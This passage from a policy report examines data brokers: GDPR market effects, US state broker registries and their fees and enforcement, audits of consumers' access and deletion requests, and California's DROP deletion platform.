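*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) tracked over 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Websites used nearly every technology company less, but Google lost relatively little and gained market share in advertising and analytics. Websites the law did not cover also cut their use of such companies.

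These results support the worry, but a rising HHI does not mean that the largest company is collecting more. Suppose a large tracker is on 60 websites and three small ones are on 20 each. The large one has half of the 120 placements, and the HHI is about 3,330. After a new law, the large tracker is on 57 sites and the small ones are on 14 each. The HHI rises 17% to about 3,910, although every tracker is on fewer sites and total placements have fallen to 99. People concerned about privacy might welcome this change even if it troubles those concerned about competition.

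The effect was also mostly temporary. Johnson and colleagues found that by the end of 2018 the number of outside companies and overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels. The effect lasted only among advertising companies, which regulators were watching most closely. Websites may have dropped small suppliers out of caution and taken them back when few fines followed. If so, the study measured how websites reacted to legal uncertainty, and strict enforcement might have had a more lasting effect.

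*The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) studies one company that tracked visitors to online travel sites. After the GDPR, the company observed about 12.5% fewer consumers because some refused tracking. It could follow the remaining consumers for longer, and they became more valuable to advertisers, which made up for part of the loss. A consent rule may therefore hurt a data company less than the industry predicts.

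None of these studies examines a law that regulates only brokers. Such a law could favour the platforms more than the GDPR did, because it would exempt companies that have a direct relationship with their users, whereas the GDPR applies to Google as well as to its smaller competitors. The obvious answer is to restrict both brokers and platforms. The Digital Markets Act already forbids the largest platforms from combining personal data from their main services with data from other sources, including brokers, unless the user consents. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between accepting this combination and paying for a service without advertisements.

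Small firms may also have less to lose than the industry suggests. In the tests described earlier, some brokers' segments were no better than chance at identifying the right people, so a shop would lose little without them. Other data, such as records for checking identity, are more useful, and a law can treat them separately.

Brokers are also less of an independent alternative to the giants than they were. LiveRamp and Acxiom now belong to two of the world's largest advertising groups, and a small agency that uses LiveRamp depends on a competitor's good behaviour and a five-year FTC order. Platforms can also cut brokers off without any new law. Stanciuc reports that Apple is blocking LiveRamp's identity tools in its Safari browser.

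## Registration: what the registries require and what they leave out

A state needs to know which companies are data brokers before it can restrict them. Brokers have generally not needed a licence to trade, so since 2019 several American states have required them to join a public registry and answer set questions. Vermont was the first, followed by California, Texas and Oregon. Connecticut and New Jersey passed laws in 2026 to set up their own registries. Nevada regulates brokers but has no registry, and Francis notes that there is no federal one.

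### How registration works

California's registry is the most detailed. A company that acted as a data broker in the previous calendar year must register by 31 January, pay a fee, answer the state's questions and open an account on DROP, the platform through which Californians send deletion requests. The state publishes the answers after the registration period ends. A broker that misses the deadline owes $200 for each day it is late, plus the fee.

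The list can omit companies that already sell data, because a company that began selling in February 2026 has until the end of January 2027 to register.

Every registry also has exemptions. California exempts activities that federal credit reporting and financial privacy laws already cover, so a company may not have to register for selling tenant reports. Tenants still have other rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Texas exempts small businesses.

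The table compares the six states' rules as they will be once the 2026 laws are fully in force. All six also require names and contact details.

| State | Who must register | Yearly fee | Main questions | Public access | Penalty for not registering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont (from January 2027) | Sellers of data on people who did not mean to deal with them | $900, plus a $20,000 bond | Sensitive data, types of buyer, security breaches | Spreadsheet to download | $200 a day |
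| California | As in Vermont | $6,000 | Sensitive data, types of buyer, numbers of consumer requests | File of all answers to download | $200 a day |
| Texas | Companies handling data they did not collect directly from the person | $300 | Categories of data, opt-outs, breaches | Full list that anyone can scroll through | $100 a day, up to $10,000 a year |
| Oregon | Sellers of data on people who were never their customers or users | $600 | Whether and how people can opt out | Search in several steps | Up to $500 a day, and $10,000 a year |
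| Connecticut (from January 2027) | Sellers of identifying data on people with whom they have no contract or similar tie | $2,500 | Data on minors, location and reproductive or sexual health | State web page with the answers | Up to $200 a day per consumer |
| New Jersey (from spring 2027) | Sellers of data on people who were never their customers, and companies that sell their own customers' data to brokers | $5,000 to $1.5 million | Opt-outs, deletion, vetting of buyers, breaches, data on minors | Public registry | $2,500 a day, with no cap |

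Vermont's governor signed H.211, *An act relating to data brokers and personal information*, on 16 June 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the old law, a broker pays $100 a year to register and at most $10,000 a year for failing to. The new law avoids California's time lag by requiring companies to register within 30 days of becoming brokers, and then by 1 July each year. It also sets a separate $25,000 penalty for giving materially incorrect information, plus $1,000 a day if the broker does not correct the error within 30 days of learning about it.

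Connecticut's SB 4, *An Act Concerning Consumer Privacy and Protection* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), took effect on 1 October 2026. From 1 January 2027, it forbids unregistered brokers to sell identifying data in the state, which makes registration closer to a licence. The original text allowed a penalty of up to $200 a day for each violation. A second law, signed on 2 June, raised this to $200 a day per consumer, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). An unregistered broker with data on 10,000 residents could owe up to $2 million a day if the state counted all of them.

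Connecticut also narrows a common exemption for public records. A company can sell information from government records without registering, unless it combines the records into profiles on a public website or uses them to make inferences about people. People-search sites, which rely heavily on such records, will find it harder to claim the exemption.

### One company under six laws

Because the definitions differ, a business can be a broker in one state and not in another. Suppose a company makes a free running app and pays other developers to include its code in their apps. The code recognises the phones of people who have the running app and records which shops they visit. The company sells this information, with names attached, but only about its own users.

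| State | Must the company register? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | It gathered the shop visits outside its dealings with its users |
| Vermont | Not in 2026, but yes from 2027 | The old law exempts data on a company's own users, and the new one follows California |
| Texas | Possibly | It depends on whether code in another company's app collects data "directly" from the phone's owner |
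| Oregon | No | The people are its users |
| Connecticut | Probably not | Users who accepted its terms probably have a contract with it |
| New Jersey | Yes, if it sells to a broker | It counts as a "data collector", a business that sells its own customers' data to brokers |

If the company had 600,000 users in New Jersey, it would pay $200,000 a year there, $6,000 in California and nothing in Oregon.

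Definitions of "consumer" also differ. SalesIntel, the Virginia company that sells business contacts, is a broker in California, where the law protects people at work as well as at home. Connecticut's definition excludes people acting in a commercial or employment role, and Vermont's new law has a similar exclusion. In either state, SalesIntel could argue that a list of sales managers and their work email addresses contains no consumers, though the argument would be weaker if the list included their mobile phone numbers.

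### New Jersey's fees

New Jersey legislators introduced A5328 on 28 June 2026, and Governor Mikie Sherrill signed it two days later, according to WilmerHale's *New Jersey Enacts Law Establishing Data Broker Registration Regime* (2026). Most of the law took effect immediately. The registry is due 270 days after the signing, according to Brandmeyer's *Data Brokers & Beyond*.

The fee depends on how many New Jersey residents a company sells data about. Cozen O'Connor's *New Jersey’s New Data Broker Law is Expensive, Expansive, and Effective Immediately* lists the steps:

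| New Jersey residents | Yearly fee |
|---|---|
| Up to 100,000 | $5,000 |
| Up to 500,000 | $50,000 |
| Up to 1 million | $200,000 |
| Up to 2 million | $500,000 |
| Up to 4.5 million | $1 million |
| Over 4.5 million | $1.5 million |

One additional person can raise a company's fee tenfold. A broker with a record on each of the state's roughly 9.5 million residents would pay about 16 cents per person a year, although some marketing records sell for under a cent. The other five states together would charge the same broker $10,300.

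Greenwood (2026) reports in *'It Would Cost Us Millions'* that the law's supporters wanted to protect consumers and hold companies such as Meta and Google accountable. The law may not cover those two, but it clearly covers companies that sell voter files to political campaigns. Data Trust, the main supplier to Republican campaigns, said it might have to drop New Jersey from its national file. L2, another supplier, said it could afford the fee but objected on principle.

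Such a fee works as a tax on holding data about many people. It may shrink the trade, which some supporters would welcome. But it also gives companies a strong reason to argue that they are not brokers, or to not register and hope to avoid detection.

New Jersey has not yet collected any fees. According to the National Law Review's *Update on New Jersey's New Data Broker Rule* (2026), the state announced on 10 July that companies need not register or pay until the registry opens, and that the first registration period should run from 1 April to 30 June 2027. Governor Sherrill had already said she would suspend enforcement because the law's ban on selling sensitive data unintentionally covered voter files.

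In December 2026, a New Jersey Senate committee voted 3–2 for a bill to fix the law. The bill would cut the top fee to $900,000, as Biryukov (2026) reports in *NJ lawmakers’ bid to fix law targeting data brokers*. A business group said many brokers earn less than that in New Jersey. An advertising trade association complained that restaurants, local publishers and car dealers might have to register. The three senators who voted for the bill said they would not have done so if it had been going straight to the full Senate, so the fees may well change again before anyone pays them.

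### What California asks

Before 2026, California asked brokers whether they collected data on minors, precise locations or reproductive health care. A law called SB 361 added many more questions for the 2026 registration. Brokers now have to say whether they collect:

- basic details such as a person's name, birthday, postcode, email address or phone number
- the login for an account with another company, along with the password or code that opens it
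- government identification numbers, such as Social Security or passport numbers
- advertising IDs for phones, IDs for internet-connected televisions, or vehicle identification numbers
- citizenship or immigration status
- union membership
- sexual orientation
- gender identity or expression
- biometric data, such as fingerprints

A broker that collects none of the listed types must name one to three of the types it collects most often. This rule will rarely apply, because almost every broker collects names, email addresses or phone numbers.

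The list does not cover race, religion, income, political views or any health condition unrelated to reproduction. Datamasters, whose lists included people with Alzheimer's disease and drug addiction, could have described those lists accurately by ticking only the box for names and contact details. It is also unclear how a broker should report a prediction. A broker that guesses from someone's apps that he is gay might claim that it has not "collected" his sexual orientation, although California's definition of personal information includes inferences.

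The other new questions are about buyers. A broker must say whether in the past year it sold data to or shared it with a foreign actor, the federal government, a state government, a law enforcement agency or a developer of generative AI. EPIC's list of brokers with foreign buyers and the count of 32 that supply AI developers come from the answers.

The question about "foreign actors" covers only China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, so a broker that sold records to any other foreign government can truthfully answer no. Brokers can leave out data they gave the police under a subpoena or court order, so a yes to the question about police should mean a voluntary sale or gift. The question about state governments does not mention cities or counties, but Vermont's new version covers local governments too.

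The answers are public. Visitors to CalPrivacy's *California Data Broker Registry* can filter the list by type of data or type of buyer, open an entry to see a broker's contact details and figures on the consumer requests it has received, and download every answer in one file. Oregon's registry is much harder to use because visitors must enter search criteria before they see any names, so someone who does not already know which brokers to look for will learn little from it.

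Even in California, brokers' answers describe each company only as a whole. A Californian can read that a broker collects precise locations and has sold data to the federal government, but cannot tell whether it sold locations or only names, or whether the sale included their own data. The state also does not ask brokers where they got their data.

### Companies missing from the lists

For *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?*, the advocacy groups Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the EFF collected registration records from California, Vermont, Texas and Oregon in April 2025, including an older California list. They combined records from the same corporate group, which left 750 groups, and counted how many were missing from each state's list.

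| State | Registry open since | Groups missing | Share of the 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2020 | 291 | 39% |
| Vermont | 2019 | 309 | 41% |
| Oregon | 2024 | 475 | 63% |
| Texas | 2024 | 524 | 70% |

The groups asked all four states to investigate, but they did not claim that every missing company had broken the law. Some gaps must come from the differing definitions, as with the running app. Other missing companies may have no data on Vermonters or be too small for the Texas law to cover. The records also go back to 2019, so some companies may have closed or merged before Texas and Oregon opened their registries. These explanations could account for many of the gaps but probably not all, since large brokers tend to hold data on people in every state.

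Comparing the lists also can't reveal brokers that registered nowhere. The true number of missing brokers could be higher or lower than the table suggests, and a state would have to investigate individual companies to find out.

### False answers and fines

In a September 2026 advisory on registration, the California Privacy Protection Agency warned brokers against submitting incorrect information, which it said it had already seen, and noted that it had brought several cases over reporting errors. The law sets a fine of $200 for each day a broker fails to register "as required by this section". The agency reads this as covering a broker that registers on time but gives a false answer. On that reading, a false answer left in the registry for a year would lead to a fine of $73,000.

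The agency does not distinguish between lies and honest mistakes. Under its interpretation, the seven brokers that told EPIC they had wrongly reported foreign sales could all be fined, even if they had only ticked the wrong box. A regulator would struggle to prove that a broker lied, and a rule that excused mistakes would give brokers little reason to check their answers.

To show how answers can go out of date, the advisory describes a hypothetical company that sells leads to shops. Later in the year, it starts selling to foreign tourism bureaus and adds passport and driving licence details to its database. A registration based only on its original business would now leave out a type of data and perhaps a foreign buyer. This could easily happen if the staff who fill in the registration do not talk to the sales staff.

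Most of California's fines have been for failing to register. National Public Data, a background-check company that lost millions of Social Security numbers in a 2024 breach, registered 230 days late, and CalPrivacy sought $46,000. S&P Global, the financial data company, registered 313 days late because of an administrative error and paid $62,600. In August 2026 SalesIntel agreed to pay $36,400, according to CalPrivacy's *In the Matter of Salesintel Research, Inc* (2026). That included its unpaid 2025 registration fee of $6,600 and another $29,800, which equals the daily fine for 149 days.

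These sums are small for companies that hold data on millions of people. SalesIntel's payment was less than 0.02 cents for each of its 200 million contacts. A broker that stayed off the list for a full year would owe about $79,000, including the fee. Since August 2026, registered brokers have also had to carry out deletion requests sent through DROP, so a company now saves more by not registering. The agency may need to find most unregistered brokers for such fines to deter them.

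The agency has begun to combine registration cases with other privacy cases. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* describes a 2026 settlement with an Iowa broker that had allegedly failed to register and had also made people supply unnecessary information to opt out of the sale of their data. Investigating a missing registration can uncover more serious problems.

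Other states have achieved less than California in enforcing registration. Texas sued Allstate and Arity over driving data and also accused Arity of not registering, but the lawsuit failed over jurisdiction. The ruling may limit what a state can do about a broker that collects its residents' data from elsewhere and refuses to cooperate. California's cases have mostly ended in settlements, which leave that question undecided.

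### Can disclosure fix a secretive trade?

Matthew Crain, an American media scholar, questioned disclosure as a remedy in *The limits of transparency* (2018), published a year before Vermont opened the first registry. He argued that secrecy in the data trade comes from the trade itself. Brokers take data from one setting, combine them with other data and sell the result to businesses as a commodity. The people the data describe are not the customers, so brokers have no commercial reason to make the trade understandable to them. A disclosure rule doesn't change this arrangement, and leaves it to each person to read the disclosures and act on them.

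The history of the registries partly supports him. A broker that has deleted its suppliers' names cannot disclose them, even if a state requires it. The burden on individuals is also real. Before DROP opened, a Californian who wanted every registered broker to delete their data had to contact each one. At ten minutes per broker, contacting the 581 brokers listed in June 2026 would have taken about 97 hours, and some of them could have bought the same data again the following week.

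Crain's critics can reply that a registry is useful to people other than the individuals in the files. Researchers who audited how brokers answer consumers' requests took their list of companies from California's registry. EPIC needed it to publish its list of brokers with foreign buyers. DROP also depends on it, because the platform can send deletion requests only to brokers the state knows about. The FTC's 2014 study covered nine companies, whereas a researcher can now start with more than 650 names.

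The two oldest registries suggest that each side is partly right. Vermont opened the first, but for years the state did little more than publish a list. Vermonters still cannot send one deletion request to all brokers, and the new law only tells officials to study the idea and report by December 2028. California's registry was a similar list until the state added a duty to delete. The list made mass deletion possible, but it gave people little control until a law required brokers to act.

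Registries are much less useful for tracing the source of a particular fact. Suppose an auditor finds that an insurer's model relied on an incorrect trait from a registered broker. The registry will list the broker's address and whether it collects precise locations, but not which companies supplied its data. None of the six laws requires brokers to name their suppliers or buyers.

A state could ask each broker to name the other registered brokers it buys from and sells to. Every sale between registered brokers would appear in both companies' answers, so officials could compare them to find omissions. The state could keep the names confidential to protect trade secrets. The answers would give the auditor's regulator a short list of companies to question next, but would not show where any single record came from. Connecticut and New Jersey could try this without passing new laws, because both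 already allow officials to add questions.

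## What individuals can find out and have deleted

A registry lists companies that people can question, but the companies have to provide the answers. Privacy laws in Europe, California and a growing number of other American states let people send an access request, a legal demand to see what a company holds about them. Most of these laws also let people demand deletion. Someone who wants to trace a wrong entry needs to see it before requesting deletion, because a broker that deletes a file also deletes any note of where the data came from.

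### One person's requests to every registered broker

In late 2024 a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, began requesting their own data from every broker in California's registry. Elina van Kempen and colleagues report the results in *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*. Of the registry's 543 entries, 89 were unusable, which left 454 brokers. Fifty of the unusable entries were duplicates that led to the same website, form or email address as another entry. Among the rest, eight websites would not load, seven had no privacy policy or contact details, and messages to 11 brokers bounced.

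California gives a company 45 days to answer a request, and another 45 if it tells the person it needs more time. No broker did so, but 195 of the 454 (43%) never answered, even though 69 of them had confirmed receiving the request. The companies that never answered included two of the three big credit bureaus and a broker that had the researcher's current address, because it had offered that address as an option in a quiz meant to verify the researcher's identity.

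Only 22 brokers sent any data, and most of the others said they held nothing. Of the 22, five sent back only what the researcher had given them in the request, and six sent a copy of the researcher's public LinkedIn profile. The two most revealing replies were a credit report and a car insurance history with policy numbers, dates and the names of other drivers.

Contacting all 454 brokers took just under ten hours, an average of 79 seconds each. The researcher worked from a template, and the timing leaves out later rounds of identity checks, so most people would need longer. Brokers with an online form answered 71.5% of the time, compared with 42.4% for those that took requests by email. Van Kempen and colleagues suspect that companies with a form are more likely to have staff who handle the requests.

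All of these results come from one person, who had lived in California only since 2021. Someone who had lived there longer might have found more files. The researchers could not check whether brokers that claimed to hold no data were telling the truth. A broker could also have a lawful reason to send little, because the law excludes publicly available information and, as the researchers read it, may not cover data collected more than 12 months earlier. But the researchers think the study understates the problem, because it covers only companies that had complied with the law at least enough to register.

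Larger and more varied tests had similar results. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, asked volunteers to request their data under several states' laws. A third of data brokers and a quarter of companies overall failed to fulfil the requests, according to its *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data* (2026). Wired reporter Reece Rogers approached 100 companies with little success, he told WBUR in *Why it's so hard to access your data from companies* (2026).

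### The identity-check paradox

California requires companies to verify a requester's identity so that they don't release personal data to the wrong person. To release the data themselves, a company must match at least three reliable details from the requester with its records and get a declaration signed under penalty of perjury. To release only the categories of data it holds, it must match two.

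A broker has no accounts for the people in its files, so it cannot ask them to log in as a shop can. It has to verify a request by comparing the details a person sends with those it already holds, and the person does not know whether it holds any. To find the few brokers that held a file, the Irvine researcher had to send personal details to hundreds that either held none or never answered. One broker wrote that "we never had this information until receiving it in your email". Four brokers added the researcher's address to their marketing lists, although the law forbids companies to use details sent with a request for any other purpose.

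Nearly every broker asked for a name and an email address, and 42% asked for all or part of a home address. Forty-five asked for information the law classes as sensitive, such as a copy of an identity document, a signature or a selfie. The researcher sent a full Social Security number to six brokers, and four of them never replied. More unusually, one broker asked for a supermarket loyalty card number, and two asked for a list of places the researcher had recently visited.

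People have complained about the identity checks required to see their own data since California's privacy law took effect in 2020. That year, Hill described in *What's the price of getting your data?* how readers were put off by the demands of Berbix, an identity-checking company that had asked her to smile for the camera before she could see her file.

Asking requesters for less personal information also carries risks. The car insurance history included the policy of the researcher's housemate, which listed the researcher as an excluded driver. The sender masked the first five characters of the housemate's eight-character driving licence number in one half of the report and the last four in the other, so only the fifth character remained hidden. Van Kempen and colleagues conclude that brokers can either demand a lot of personal information, which harms the person asking, or demand little,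 which helps impostors.

The two brokers with the most sensitive files reduced the risk of giving data to an impostor, who would have to intercept a letter, by mailing the data or a link to it to the researcher's home. But the method depends on the broker having linked the right address to the right person, and in marketing files such links are often wrong.

Requests to stop selling data carry much less risk, because an impostor who sends one gains nothing. California forbids companies from demanding proof of identity for these requests. Acxiom follows this rule, but many other brokers do not.

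### Missing forms and unreported numbers

Gueorguieva and colleagues audited the request process without sending requests under a real name. Californians have six rights over their data: to have it deleted, to have it corrected, to learn what a company collects, to learn what the company sells, to stop the sale, and to limit the use of sensitive data. The researchers sampled 250 of the 522 brokers registered in 2025, chosen to include brokers that reported many requests, few requests and none, and weighted the results to represent the whole registry.

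They found that 43% of brokers did not let people use all six rights. The same percentage ignored the Irvine researcher, but this is a coincidence, because offering a way to make a request is different from answering it. Deletion was available at 88% of brokers, and 92% let people ask what data the broker had collected, so the gaps were mostly in less familiar rights.

Among brokers of all kinds, 37% demanded proof of identity for requests where the law forbids them to ask for it, and 43% made people enter the same details several times for different requests. One opt-out form required eight CAPTCHAs in a row. Regulators have begun to punish such practices. In March 2026 CalPrivacy fined Ford $375,703 for making people verify their identity before it would stop selling their data.

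The researchers also checked whether brokers published the yearly figures that California requires, such as how many requests of each type they had received, granted and refused. They read all 522 privacy policies in June 2025 and again 45 days after the 1 July deadline. Only 9% of brokers reported on every type of request, and 45% reported nothing. The 9% excludes any broker that left out a single number, and some brokers may have been late. But for any single type of request, no more than 53% of brokers reported a figure. There is no fine for failing to publish the figures.

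The published numbers are also unreliable. When the researchers later compared the figures on brokers' websites with those the brokers had filed with the state for the same year, only 27 of 457 brokers had given identical numbers in both places.

Even so, very few people seem to ask brokers what data they hold on them. Among brokers that reported, the median received 7,037 deletion requests in 2024 and ten requests to see the data it collected. Commercial services and an advertising industry tool send deletion and opt-out requests in bulk, which probably explains much of the difference. Brokers that received few requests of any kind were three times as likely to offer no way to use some of the six rights (55% against 18%). They may have neglected a process that hardly anyone used, or people may have given up on a process that did not work. The data do not show which explanation is right.

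Staff of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) reported that data brokers had put code on their opt-out pages that hid the pages from search results, making it harder for people to find them. Four companies, Comscore, Telesign, 6sense and IQVIA, made their pages easier to reach after Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to them.

Gueorguieva and colleagues accept that some friction protects people from impostors. Their audit predates California's central deletion system. They want the state to require standard forms and let people sue brokers. Currently, if a broker ignores a Californian's request, that person can generally only complain to CalPrivacy.

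### What a full answer looks like

Some volunteers in the Consumer Reports project got much more than a LinkedIn profile. The organisation shared the results with the newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup. The Markup's *Who’s buying your personal data* (2026), by Colin Lecher, focuses on Acxiom because it is large and answered in detail. Tracey Reed, who works for a non-profit in Oregon, received 58 pages covering her supposed income, education and jobs, her online shopping and charitable giving, and the latitude and longitude of her home. She said much of it was wrong.

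Across the files that the reporters read, Acxiom had made predictions in more than 3,000 categories. The table gives a selection.

| Subject | What Acxiom predicted |
|---|---|
| Family | Ages and genders of children |
| Shopping | Likelihood, out of 100, of spending money at Nike or Buffalo Wild Wings, or of wanting a Tesla Cybertruck |
| Money | Response to an offer to consolidate student loans, ability to pay medical bills |
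| Health | Alcohol use, body mass index, likelihood of having a mammogram |
| Hardship | Likelihood of going short of food |

A score of 70 for a Cybertruck looks more precise than the brokers' accuracy record justifies. The Markup's *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here's what's in them* (2026) describes one report that contained six different guesses at the same person's age. A buyer who received only one guess would not know about the other five.

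The privacy experts Lecher interviewed thought the list of buyers was the most revealing part. Acxiom named more than 100 companies, including the insurers GEICO and State Farm, the banks Citi and JPMorgan Chase, the drug company Janssen, and General Motors. Consumer Reports disclosed that its membership department uses information from brokers, including Acxiom, to estimate who might join.

Acxiom named its buyers because some state laws now leave it little choice. Oregon's law, in force since July 2024, entitles people to a list of the specific companies that received data, but the business may choose whether to list those that received that person's data or those that received anyone's. Minnesota's law, which took effect a year later, requires a list specific to the individual and allows a general one only if the company does not keep such records for each person. Other states have adopted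 versions of the rule. Experian publishes a single list for residents of Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Rhode Island. It includes Amazon, Disney, Hulu and two other brokers, Acxiom and LiveRamp.

A general list of recipients shows only where a person's data may have gone. Even knowing the actual recipient may not help. Oregon's law does not apply to some banks, credit unions and insurance companies, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Privacy Law FAQs for Consumers*, so an Oregonian who learns that a bank or insurer bought their data from Acxiom may have no right under that law to ask what it did with the data. Car manufacturers, by contrast, have had to answer Oregonians' requests about vehicle data since September 2025, regardless of how many customers they have in the state.

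California requires companies to disclose only the categories of third parties that receive data. A Californian could learn that a broker sells to "financial services companies", while an Oregonian would see the name Citi. In May 2026, Consumer Reports (2026) asked CalPrivacy to require companies to list the specific third parties.

None of these American laws requires a broker to name its suppliers. California again requires only categories. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, members of Congress asked Acxiom for its sources in 2012, and the company refused to list them, citing trade secrets. It offered only broad descriptions such as corporate, government and "self-reported" sources. An Oregonian can now trace their data from Acxiom to its buyers, but finding out who first recorded a wrong income is as hard as it was in 2012.

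### The European right to sources and recipients

The GDPR covers both directions, since people can ask a company where their data came from as well as who received them.

Companies and privacy campaigners disagreed for years about how precisely a company must say who has received a person's data, because the law mentions "recipients or categories of recipient". An Austrian asked the national postal company, Österreichische Post, which sells addresses for marketing, who had received his data. It told him the kinds of customer it supplied, such as mail-order firms, charities and political parties. In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the person asking can choose between specific recipients and categories, and that a company asked for specific recipients must identify them unless it cannot do so or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. The court reasoned that people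 cannot ask a recipient to correct or delete their data if they do not know who it is.

The duty to name sources is weaker, because it covers only information that the company has. If the childless man in the toy shop lived in Europe, he could ask the insurer where it got the information that he was a parent. If the insurer named the profile broker, he could then ask the broker, then the location aggregator, then the maker of the code in his weather app. Each company has a month to answer, so the search could take four months even if they all met the deadline, and it would end at the first company that had deleted its supplier's name.

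Europeans do not seem much more likely than Californians to get a reply when they request their data. Van Kempen and colleagues list earlier tests of the GDPR, in which between 55% and 93% of websites and apps responded to access requests. In most of these tests, the companies already had a direct relationship with the researchers, which makes answering easier. The closest European equivalent to a test of brokers is a 2018 study of 36 online tracking services, of which 58% replied, compared with 57% of Californian brokers. These rates count any reply, whether or not it was useful.

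Europeans have a stronger right than Californians, but unlike California, Europe has no registry of brokers, so Europeans have no list of companies to use it on.

### Paying someone else to ask

Several companies will send deletion requests for customers, for between $20 and $300 a year. *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them: Optery, Kanary, Mozilla Monitor and Incogni. The researchers paid for subscriptions for volunteers across the United States and, after 30 days, asked them to check the records the services had found. Seventy-one volunteers completed the study.

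Only 41.1% of the records the services found were about the volunteer. The rest presumably belonged to people with similar names or birthdays, so the services may have been deleting strangers' records. On average, they removed 48.2% of the records they had found for each person. More than three-quarters of the volunteers were students, who have shorter histories than most adults. Some brokers may also have needed more than a month to delete the records.

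The services also cover different brokers. Ten of them published lists of the brokers they cover, 1,759 in total, and only ten brokers were on every list. A customer has to give each service at least a name, email address and city, so getting data deleted again requires disclosing personal data, this time to an additional company.

### How California's deletion platform works

California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) replaces hundreds of identity checks with one. Only Californians can use it, and it costs them nothing.

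A person first proves to the state, through a government sign-in service, that they live in California. They then enter their name, date of birth, postcode, email addresses and phone numbers. They can add the advertising ID of a phone, the ID of an internet-connected television or a car's identification number. DROP standardizes these details, hashes them and sorts the hashes into lists by type, so a broker that works with email addresses can fetch a list of hashed email addresses.

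According to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*, every registered broker has had to fetch the lists relevant to its data at least once every 45 days since 1 August 2026. The broker converts its records to the same format, hashes them in the same way and looks for identical strings. It finds a match if it already has a person's email address, and otherwise gets only a string it cannot easily turn back into one. This largely avoids the paradox that the Irvine researcher encountered. Brokers also may not contact people to verify a request.

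When a broker finds a match, it must delete all the personal information linked to that identifier, including its inferences, unless an exemption applies. *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026), by the law firm Manatt, explains the exception for shared identifiers. If one email address matches several people, the broker must stop selling all their data but does not delete any of it. So if a husband and wife share an email account and only she signs up, the broker must also stop selling his data, but it keeps her file.

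The broker reports one of four results for each request: deleted, opted out, exempt or not found. If it refuses, it must identify the legal provision it relied on, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion obligations under DROP are here!* (2026). The broker then repeats the process every 45 days, deleting anything it has bought about the person since, and it may not sell new data about them. A broker has 45 days after receiving a request to finish the deletion, so someone who signs up the day after a broker has fetched its lists could wait about 90 days.

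Suppose the man from the toy shop lives in California and signs up with his name, date of birth, postcode and email address, but does not know his phone's advertising ID.

| Company | What it can match | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Weather app | Exempt for its own users | Keeps the data |
| Maker of the embedded code | Advertising ID only | "Not found" |
| Location aggregator | Advertising ID only | "Not found" |
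| Profile broker | Email address and advertising ID | Deletes the profile and the "parent" label |
| Life insurance company | Not a broker | Keeps the "yes" in its table |

The two companies that know where he has been would keep their records and could truthfully report that they had found no match. If he added his advertising ID, both would have to delete them. Van Kempen and colleagues note that iPhone owners have to install another company's app to see this ID.

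### What is known about the results

More than 500,000 people had registered by 25 August 2026, according to a CalPrivacy statement reprinted in MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026). That is a little over 1% of California's population. By comparison, the median broker that published figures for 2024 received about 3,300 requests of all kinds that year.

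Registrations show how many people want their data deleted, but not how much brokers have deleted. CalPrivacy said it would review what brokers did in the first 90 days, a period that ended in late October. The split between the four results will need careful interpretation, because a high share of "not found" could mean that brokers hold fewer files than people fear, that they hold files under identifiers people did not enter, or that some brokers did not search thoroughly.

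A broker that ignores the lists takes a much larger risk than one that fails to register, because the fine is $200 per day for each request. A broker with files on 50,000 of the 500,000 people would owe $10 million for each day of delay. CalPrivacy may not try to collect that much from a small company, but the threat should be enough to make a large one comply.

Proving that a broker has failed to delete data is harder. From January 2028, brokers must hire an independent auditor every three years and give the report to CalPrivacy if it asks. An auditor could check the deletion lists against a broker's live database, where any match that is neither exempt nor shared would be a violation. This would test the database well but miss any copy that an analyst had saved elsewhere. Until the audits begin, the state must rely mostly on the brokers' own reports, and the industry has a poor record of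 publishing accurate figures.

### Copies, exemptions and lost evidence

A broker must pass a DROP request on to its service providers and contractors, the companies that process data for it, but not to its customers. An insurer, landlord or advertiser that bought the data last year therefore keeps its copy. A customer that is itself a registered broker will get the same request from DROP, so deletion can reach several companies in a resale chain at once.

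Under California's older deletion right, a company that deletes a person's data must normally tell the businesses to which it sold the data to delete it too, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. But that right covers only data that a company collected from the person, and brokers get theirs from others. A deletion request through DROP covers the brokers' own files but not the copies they have sold. The GDPR avoids this gap by requiring a company that erases data to inform each recipient, subject to a similar exception, and to name the recipients if the person asks.

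DROP does not cover publicly available information, so much of what people-search sites sell, including details from property records, is exempt. Credit and tenant reports are also exempt, so a tenant cannot use DROP to remove a false eviction record. People who sign up and then find their address on a people-search site may think DROP has failed, but the site may be acting legally.

Deletion can also make an error harder to trace. CalPrivacy can learn from the status "Record deleted" that the broker had a file, but not what was in it, who supplied it or who had bought it. A driver who wants to know why an insurer raised the premium will learn nothing from an access request to the broker if the driver has already had the file deleted. People in that position would do better to ask for their files first. They have time to do so because a DROP request can wait, but few of those who signed up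 are likely to have thought of it.

### Data that have already trained a model

Deleting a person's data from a database does not change a model that a company has already trained on it. For many models, this hardly matters to the person. Suppose a broker predicts income from the average of 10,000 people, which is $60,000, and then deletes the data of one person who earns $200,000. The average of the other 9,999 is about $14 lower. Nobody could work out that person's income from the old average, and the broker can quickly recalculate it without them. Scoring models with a few hundred inputs are also easy to update, since retraining one may take minutes or hours.

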